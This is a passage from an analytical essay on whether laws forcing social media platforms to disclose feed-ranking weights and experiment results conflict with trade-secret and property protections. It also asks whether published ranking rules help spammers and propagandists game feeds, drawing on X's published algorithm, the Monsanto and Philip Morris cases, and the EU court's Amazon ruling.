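| Experiment results | Intact unless published or leaked | High for design lessons, doubtful for evidence of harm | Facebook restricted staff access to sensitive research after Haugen's leaks |

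A company that publicly describes part of its system loses trade-secret protection only for that part. Meta cannot claim that the predictions in its Instagram notice or the formula that Chen and colleagues printed are secret, but it can still claim protection for the weights. The EU directive also protects a secret combination of well-known parts, so a company could publish each signal separately and still claim protection for the way it combines them. X cannot make its August weights secret again, but it could protect later values if it stopped publishing them.

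Weights are less useful to a competitor than they may seem, because they are tuned to one platform's predictions. Suppose a rival copies a reply weight of 5, but its own model estimates the chance of a reply at twice the true figure. Replies would then count as if their weight were 10, and the rival's feed might get worse. The rival could still learn from the weights what the first company's tests had found, for instance that replies bring people back more than likes do.

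The strength of a trade-secret claim over experiment results depends partly on why the company wants secrecy. If a test shows that a new ranking term raises visits, competitors could use the result in their own feeds. Disclosing a finding that the feed keeps teenagers awake would also hurt the company, but mainly because parents and regulators would react. A trade-secret claim over that finding is weak under the American statute, which protects information only if other people could profit from it. The claim may be a little stronger in Europe, because the directive's preamble also mentions harm to the holder's business interests.

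### The cost of publication

Publication can't be undone. If a court strikes down a disclosure law a year after it takes effect, competitors will still know the ranking methods that companies disclosed. They will have paid nothing for that knowledge, and companies that expect this may invest less in improving their feeds.

A hypothetical platform spends €10 million on tests and finds ranking weights that earn it an extra €4 million a year until competitors copy them. It needs two and a half years of secrecy to recover its money. If a law makes it publish the weights after three months and competitors copy them at once, it earns only an extra €1 million and would have been better off not running the tests.

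In that case, running fewer tests would be a real loss to society if the tests helped people find posts they valued, but not if they mainly led to better ways to keep people scrolling. The example assumes perfect copying, which is unlikely for weights and more plausible for code.

Competitors can copy what they see on a platform even if its algorithm is secret. Sun notes that YouTube and Facebook changed their algorithms to promote short videos after TikTok's success, without having TikTok's code. But TikTok's owner, ByteDance, has sold parts of its recommendation system to other companies, so the part competitors can't see is evidently worth money too.

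### Forced disclosure as a taking of property

In the United States, companies can also object on constitutional grounds. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without fair compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this protection covers trade secrets.

Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency health, safety and environmental data before it could sell a pesticide. The data had cost the company more than $23.6 million. The agency could use the data to assess competitors' products and disclose much of it to the public. Whether this was a taking depended on what the law had led Monsanto to expect when it submitted the data.

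| Date of submission | What the law provided | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | No promise of confidentiality | No taking |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | Confidentiality for data marked as trade secrets | Possible taking |
| From 1 October 1978 | Disclosure of health and safety data | No taking |

From October 1978, Monsanto submitted data knowing that the Environmental Protection Agency could disclose it, in exchange for permission to sell its pesticides. Even for data submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the law protected trade secrets from disclosure, the Supreme Court would not block disclosure, because Monsanto could claim compensation afterwards.

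The 1978 law opened safety data to the public but generally protected manufacturing processes, and it barred the agency from giving the data to foreign or multinational pesticide companies without consent. A feed law on the same pattern would require platforms to publish the results of experiments on users, but not their code.

Massachusetts went further with tobacco and lost in *Philip Morris, Incorporated v. Reilly* (First Circuit, 2002). A 1996 state law required companies to report every added ingredient in each brand, in order of quantity. The state could publish a list whenever doing so "could reduce risks to public health". Two of the three judges found an unconstitutional taking, but for different reasons, so Judge Juan Torruella's lead opinion carries less weight than a majority opinion would.

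Torruella relied on several facts. The companies had tried and failed to reconstruct each other's recipes, and nobody disputed that the lists would make this much easier. Some of the brands were worth billions of dollars. The state needed to show only that publication might help, and it had not shown that narrower rules would fail. The companies had accepted the rules in Texas, which collected similar lists but kept trade secrets confidential, and in Minnesota, which published only the use of certain harmful substances.

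Torruella also distinguished Monsanto's position from that of the tobacco companies. Monsanto had received a registration and, for new active ingredients, ten years of exclusive use of its data. Massachusetts offered only permission to keep selling a legal product, and Torruella did not consider that a benefit for which a company must give up its secrets.

Advance notice therefore helps a government's case but does not guarantee that it will win. After *Monsanto*, a company that submits information under a known disclosure rule has little ground to object when the government applies the rule. But the tobacco companies had developed their recipes before the law passed and sued before handing them over, and Torruella held that a state cannot abolish existing property by announcing that it will.

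The case for disclosure is stronger in one respect for ranking weights than for tobacco recipes, because a cigarette recipe may last for decades while Instagram constantly retunes its weights. Vermont passed its law in 2025 and will apply it from January 2027, so platforms will probably have chosen most of the weights it covers after they knew about the duty to disclose. The companies' trade-secret claim is stronger for older code and for basic system designs that have changed little since the law passed.

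Courts have been sceptical of two recent claims that disclosure laws take trade secrets. Oregon requires drug makers to report information about their prices and costs, and lets the state publish trade secrets if the public interest requires it. The state had never used that power when the Ninth Circuit (2025) rejected a claim that the law was a taking on its face. Judge Carlos Bea, who dissented on another point, agreed on this one. He reasoned that no company could reasonably expect absolute secrecy in Oregon, because the state's trade-secret law had long contained a public-interest exception. The drug makers' association, PhRMA (2026), has petitioned the Supreme Court.

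The other case concerns a California law that makes AI developers publish summaries of their training data. xAI sued, and the research institute LawAI thinks xAI's claim may be stronger because the law also covers models released before it was passed. In March 2026, a federal court nevertheless refused to suspend the law and considered the takings claim too abstract, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November, Popular AI reports in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

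### Disclosing less, or to fewer people

Sun accepts that feed algorithms are trade secrets but argues for proportionate disclosure. On this view, a company's right to secrecy carries a responsibility to the public, and the company must reveal as much as the interests in democracy, safety and equality require. Legislators, regulators and judges would decide how much that is.

"Proportionate" does not specify how much must be disclosed, but Torruella's comparison with Texas and Minnesota suggests asking whether a narrower disclosure would achieve the same purpose. A user choosing between two apps may need only a list of signals in order of importance, but someone who wants to detect a change like Facebook's cut to its reshare weight needs the numerical weights. The public purpose therefore has to be settled before the amount of disclosure.

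In *The Black Box Society* (2015), the legal scholar Frank Pasquale proposes **qualified transparency**, which involves deciding how much a company should reveal, to whom and how quickly. A few trusted experts or officials might see everything in confidence, while the public receives a summary. This fits trade-secret law well, because a secret stays protected if everyone who receives it has a duty to keep it. A three-month delay in publishing a table of ranking weights could also help. If the platform had already retuned the weights, the table would be much less useful to competitors, but journalists could still see how the platform's priorities had changed.

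Trade-secret law also makes exceptions for the public interest. The EU directive protects journalists who exercise their freedom of expression and people who reveal wrongdoing to protect the general public interest. The American statute protects people who report a suspected crime in confidence to an official or a lawyer. These exceptions would shield an employee who leaked evidence of illegal conduct to the right person, but they do not require a company to publish anything.

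Other rules leave room for compulsory disclosure. The EU directive does not affect laws that require companies to reveal trade secrets to the public or the authorities in the public interest, so a company can't use it to avoid Article 27 of the DSA. In a 1919 case about ingredient lists, which Torruella discusses, the U.S. Supreme Court held that manufacturers have no constitutional right to sell goods without giving buyers "fair information" about them. Torruella suggests that "fair information" may be less than a full recipe. For a feed, it might be the main signals and their rough importance.

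The DSA uses qualified transparency in several places. Under Article 40(5), a platform that cites trade secrets when asking to change a request for researcher access must propose another way to provide the data, or other data that would serve the request's purpose. It might offer access through a secure computer system instead of a copy of the data, or test results without the code that produced them.

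Article 40(5) does not apply when regulators ask how a recommender system works. Regulators must take account of trade secrets, which Freshfields expects to cause difficulty in practice, but platforms have no general right to refuse their requests on grounds of secrecy. The Court of Justice took a similar approach to requests from individuals in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, where a court or authority weighs the trade secret against the individual's interests.

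The edited risk and audit reports that platforms publish follow the same pattern. Their weakness is that the platform is the first to decide what to remove, so a reader who finds a gap can't tell whether the platform took out a formula or an embarrassing result.

### Amazon's challenge to the Digital Services Act

The main European test of these safeguards is *Amazon EU Sàrl v Commission*, which the EU General Court decided on 19 November 2025. Amazon challenged the designation of its online shop as a very large online platform. It argued that the resulting duties, including audits, researcher access and a recommendation option without profiling, violated its freedom to conduct a business and other rights under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

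The court agreed that the duties interfere with the freedom to conduct a business, because they can be expensive and technically difficult. But lawmakers have broad discretion in this field, so Amazon had to show that the rules were manifestly inappropriate, and it failed to do so. The court added that consumer protection can justify even substantial losses for some companies. It also found that requiring an option without profiling limits a platform's freedom of expression, but that the limit is justified because the platform can still offer its profiled version.

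The court quickly rejected Amazon's property claim. The company had given no arguments for it, and the court said that administrative burdens do not deprive a platform of ownership. The court therefore did not need to decide when revealing a trade secret destroys the owner's property right in it, a question the U.S. Supreme Court decided in *Monsanto*.

The court examined the confidentiality claim more closely. The Charter's right to private life extends to business information, and a law may limit that right only as far as strictly necessary. The court upheld researcher access because a regulator must make a reasoned request, researchers must show that they can keep the data confidential, and the platform can invoke Article 40(5).

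Amazon also challenged the public archive of advertisements that Article 39 requires, which shows who paid for each advertisement and the main criteria for targeting it. As a less harmful alternative, the company proposed qualified transparency, which would give access only to researchers and authorities. The court rejected this because consumers, journalists and consumer groups also use the archive to check advertisements, so confidential access is not always an adequate substitute for publication.

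The court might still reject a duty to publish ranking weights. It noted that the archive omits data on how well each advertisement worked, which Amazon considered the most sensitive information, and that advertising brought in only 7 per cent of Amazon's revenue. Ranking is central to a social media company's business, so publishing the weights would affect the company more than the archive affects Amazon. Amazon has appealed, as Tar reports in *Amazon appeals EU court ruling upholding most stringent digital law obligations* (2026).

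### Whether disclosure has cost a platform its advantage

Technology companies have given courts little evidence that disclosure makes them lose their competitive advantage. Amazon argued that the archive would make its shop less attractive to advertisers, but the General Court found that it had produced no evidence of this. Amazon's economic study cited a study from 1953 to support the claim that competitors could copy a successful advertising strategy, but the court doubted that its conclusions applied to online platforms.

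Groups that support the California law argue that xAI has complied with it "without apparent harm to its business" (Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, 2026). Even if they are right, a summary of training data reveals much less than a ranking formula would.

Monsanto is somewhat better evidence. The company kept expanding its research after the 1978 law opened its safety data to the public, and the Supreme Court took this as a sign that Monsanto accepted the bargain. But Monsanto still had its period of exclusive use, and none of the disclosure laws discussed so far would give a social media company one.

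There is little evidence from feeds about whether disclosure harms platforms. X published its weights voluntarily and withheld its trained model. Engineers at Instagram and LinkedIn describe their methods in papers, which suggests that their employers expect to lose little from what the papers contain, but it does not show that publishing the rest would be harmless. Competitors have no reason to admit to copying, so a loss from disclosure could be hard to detect.

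Vermont's law may provide a better test if the attorney general reads it as requiring platforms to disclose numerical weights. Researchers could check whether the weights of competing platforms move closer together after the first notices in 2027. Convergence would suggest copying, although platforms might also converge because they respond to the same users and advertisers.

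## The objection that disclosure helps people manipulate the feed

Spammers and propagandists, like competitors, could exploit a published ranking rule. Platforms use replies, shares and viewing time to estimate things they can't measure directly, such as whether a post is worth reading. People who know exactly how each of these signals counts can inflate them without making better posts. The feed then gets worse for the users disclosure is meant to help.

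In the earlier example, post A has a 0.10 chance of a like and a 0.01 chance of a reply. Suppose its author adds "Agree or disagree?" at the end, which raises the predicted chance of a reply to 0.03 without making the post any better.

| | Post A | Post A with the question | Post B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply worth 5 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Reply worth 1 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.07 |

If a reply has a weight of 5, adding the question moves post A from second place to first. If the weight is 1, post A was already first, and the question adds only 0.02 to its score, as much as a prettier picture that raised its chance of a like by 0.02. Authors have to guess which trick is worth the effort unless the platform publishes the weight.

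### After X published its weights

People who wanted more reach used X's weights at once. On 13 August 2026, the day of the release, Malk told readers in *Elon just dropped the ENTIRE X algorithm* that a shared link was worth 40 likes and that "most people are still optimizing for likes". Four days later, Hutchinson (2026) relayed Business Insider's advice on working within the system in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*. By the end of the month, Houghton (2026) had explained to musicians in *X Opens Algorithm* how video, replies and links affected their promotion.

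Some of this advice soon went out of date. Mick reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread from December 2026, that the value of a like had risen from 0.5 to 0.708 while copying a link was still worth 20. A copied link was therefore worth about 28 likes, down from Malk's figure of 40.

Although advice doesn't show that people changed how they post, X's later changes suggest that they did, or that X expected them to. On 19 November X added labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click, and according to Mick its code includes a check for "copy link bait". But X was already acting against such posts before it published the weights. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *X updates its engagement bait detection* that in July X used Grok to remove accounts from its revenue-sharing programme for soliciting engagement.

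People had offered tips even while the weights were secret. Bekavac and Mayer found that commentary on the September 2025 code, in which every weight was zero, consisted largely of informal posts about decoding the algorithm or gaining reach. A researcher could measure the effect of publication by counting how many posts from before and after 13 August include a request for readers to copy a link, both on X and on a platform that published nothing.

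### When secrecy is justified

Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, argue that companies and governments exaggerate the danger of manipulation. The two law professors define the problem narrowly. Disclosure does harm only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The decision relies on a stand-in that is loosely tied to what the decision-maker cares about.
2. People can change the stand-in, and the reward is worth the cost.
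3. The change leads to a worse decision.

Someone who learns that lenders reward prompt payment and starts paying on time has acted strategically, but she has also become a better borrower. The third condition fails, so disclosure has done no harm. Similarly, an author who learns that "not interested" carries a heavy penalty and stops showing football fans posts about cookery has improved the feed.

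Cofone and Strandburg add that some criteria are so obviously relevant that people will assume they count. Disclosing such a criterion can encourage manipulation only if it reveals details about how the criterion affects the decision. They also think complicated models are hard to manipulate, because people may have to change many things at once to get a different result.

Their argument is less reassuring for feeds than for the parole, loan and job decisions they mainly discuss. They consider it safe to disclose what a model predicts, since a prisoner who learns that it predicts rearrest still doesn't know how to lower the prediction. But an author who learns that a feed predicts replies can try writing posts that attract them. They also expect few people to falsify the data, because doing so usually means breaking into a database, but on social media anyone with a set of fake accounts can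 add false likes.

Engagement is also a loose measure of users' interest. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a Stanford-led study which found that X's feed wrongly treats outrage as a sign of interest. Cofone and Strandburg point out that a company with a weak measure has a convenient reason to keep it secret, although it could look for a better one instead.

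Their conditions give different answers for different parts of a ranking system.

| | Cost of faking it | Harm if people do | What publication adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account age | Low for anyone who can buy old accounts | Spam avoids checks on new accounts | The exact cut-off |
| Replies | Low, since a question or an insult may be enough | Depends on the conversation | The size of the reward |
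| Watch time | Higher, since people or bots must spend the time | Padded videos | Little, except for any minimum length |
| Spam thresholds | Often very low | Spam reaches more people | Nearly everything a spammer needs |

The case for secrecy is strongest for spam thresholds. Mick found a rule in X's code, still switched off, that would cut the score of a stranger's post by 70 per cent if the post had more than 7 reposts per 100 likes. If X turned the rule on, a stranger's post with 10 reposts, 100 likes and a score of 0.20 would drop to 0.06. Someone who knew the threshold could buy 43 fake likes to bring the ratio just under 7 per 100 and restore the full score.

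The effect of disclosure is less clear for replies. Everyone can guess that replies matter, so listing them as a signal reveals very little, but disclosing their weight lets authors judge how much effort to put into getting them. That effort produces both good conversations and quarrels.

### Who can work out the rules anyway

Secrecy protects a rule only if people can't discover it by experiment. *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025), for example, measured the effect of the rate of comments and undesirable activity on a post's rank in Reddit's r/popular feed without inside access. The study also describes YouTube creators who change their work "blindly" in the hope that the algorithm will favor it.

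Professionals can run experiments much more easily than ordinary users. X labels some very quick replies to strangers as spam for 30 days. If the cut-off were somewhere between 1 and 60 seconds, a spammer with 60 spare accounts could have each one wait a different number of seconds, see which ones X labels, and find it in an afternoon. A person with one account could have to wait 30 days after each wrong guess. Marketing agencies have a similar advantage with ordinary ranking rules, because they can compare results across many clients.

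Secrecy may therefore handicap ordinary users most. Publication narrows the gap between them and professionals, particularly now that AI can help people read code. Mick, for example, uses Anthropic's Claude to turn every X release into a list of tips. However, spammers can use the same tools to learn effortlessly a rule that once took them weeks to discover. That harm probably outweighs the gain in fairness for a spam threshold, but probably not for the weight given to replies, which professionals can estimate and honest authors can use.

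### A model of manipulation by the platform

Platforms can manipulate users too. *Algorithm Transparency and Search Manipulation* (Boleslavsky, Jungbauer and Shadmehr, 2026) examines this with a mathematical model of a shopping site. The model has one platform, one shopper and two products. The shopper knows what the familiar product is worth to her. The new product is either a better match or worthless to her, and the platform knows which. The platform earns more by selling the new product, and it chooses which product she sees first.

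Some shoppers, called *captive*, find it so hard to look further that they buy whatever comes first. Others, called *searchers*, can look at the second product with less effort. Looking at the new product sometimes reveals whether it is a good match.

If the ranking rule is secret, the platform does best by always putting the new product first. If the shopper understands the rule, she also learns from the order, and the platform can design the rule to change her mind. Boleslavsky and colleagues use "transparency" to mean this understanding, not access to code or weights.

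The effect depends on how likely the shopper thinks it is that the new product suits her. In an invented case, a good match is worth 1 and the familiar product 0.6. Looking further costs a searcher 0.1, one shopper in five is captive, and a look at the new product settles whether it suits her one time in five. The model then gives these results:

| Chance that the new product suits her | Rule | Sales of the new product | Captive's average benefit | Searcher's average benefit |
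|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Secret | 26% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| 40% | Transparent | 74% | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| 10% | Secret | 22% | 0.10 | 0.51 |
| 10% | Transparent | 28% | 0.09 | 0.52 |

At 40 per cent, everyone gains from transparency. The platform shows the familiar product first in a fifth of visits, and only when it is the better match. Seeing the new product first therefore makes searchers think it more likely to suit them, which is just enough to persuade them to stop there unless they discover that it doesn't.

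At 10 per cent, the platform puts the new product first only when it is a bad match, so seeing the familiar product first now suggests that the new one is worth a look. Searchers can follow this hint, but captives can't, so captives never get the new product when it suits them. With other numbers, searchers can lose as well. At 50 per cent or more in this case, transparency changes nothing, because the platform puts the new product first with or without it.

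More transparency can also undo the gain. Suppose the platform adds a separate recommendation, such as "best for you", and the shopper understands how it works. The platform can then use the recommendation to persuade her while always putting the profitable product first. In the 40 per cent case, both kinds of shopper end up with only the benefit they had under secrecy. Boleslavsky and colleagues suggest requiring platforms to make whatever they recommend easy to inspect and buy.

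The model doesn't test the objection about spammers, because it has no authors or sellers who try to trick the ranking. It shows that a platform may redesign its ranking once it has to explain it, so lawmakers can't assume that a feed will stay the same after disclosure. Its results on who gains are harder to apply to a feed. A viewer can scroll past a bad post in a second, so few people are captive in the model's sense, and a platform that sells advertising wants hours of attention rather than one sale. The results also depend on the shopper understanding the rule and drawing the right conclusion from it, but a feed user who never reads the notice is in much the same position as if the ranking were secret.

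### Publishing most of the rule

Cofone and Strandburg suggest that decision-makers can often disclose their criteria without revealing the weights, as Canadian banks do for mortgages. For a feed, this would make manipulation harder, but it would hide changes like Facebook's cut to its reshare weight. Publishing rough groups of weights, or the exact figures after a delay, would give the public more of the information it needs.

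Delayed publication works best for values that change often. X's weight for "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −53.07 in early November and −55.72 in December. With a three-month delay, a manipulator would have had the wrong number in November. A delay does less to protect stable values. The weight for copying a link was the same in August and December, so people seeking shares would only have had to wait longer for the correct number.

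The security review that Musk promised before X publishes its whole codebase would also give engineers time to fix weaknesses that are safe only while the code is secret. But TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reports that he promised to publish everything without exception, which would presumably include the spam thresholds.

Withholding anti-abuse thresholds works better for the rules that spammers could exploit most easily. When Reddit published its code, it kept secret the "vote fuzzing" part, which protects its voting system from spambots. But people whose posts a filter wrongly catches can't see why. A platform could reduce this problem by telling them which label it applied, publishing how often each label is wrong, and giving the thresholds to a regulator or auditor in confidence. It should also have to list the rules it withholds, or it could describe any embarrassing part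 of the ranking as an anti-abuse measure.

Platforms can also give more weight to signals that are hard to fake. X gives 0.274 for a predicted click and a further 0.385 if it expects the person to stay for at least 10 seconds, so a misleading headline that people click and quickly leave scores less than half of what a post they read can score. X's May 2026 code counted video views only for videos above a minimum length, according to *X just open sourced its algorithm*. X has applied the same idea to creator payments. PPC Land's *X exposes algorithm secrets* reports that X stopped paying creators for replies unless the replies got views in the home timeline.

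According to X's description of the labels it added in November, a post labelled as reply bait gets no credit for predicted replies, although Mick could not confirm that the last switch was on. Under that rule, adding the question would lower post A's score to the 0.10 it earns from likes, below both the 0.15 it had without the question and post B's 0.19. Publishing this rule discourages manipulation because it gives authors a reason not to add such questions. But an author with a sincere question would lose the same credit if Grok mistook it for bait, and X's August release left out the instructions that would show how Grok decides.
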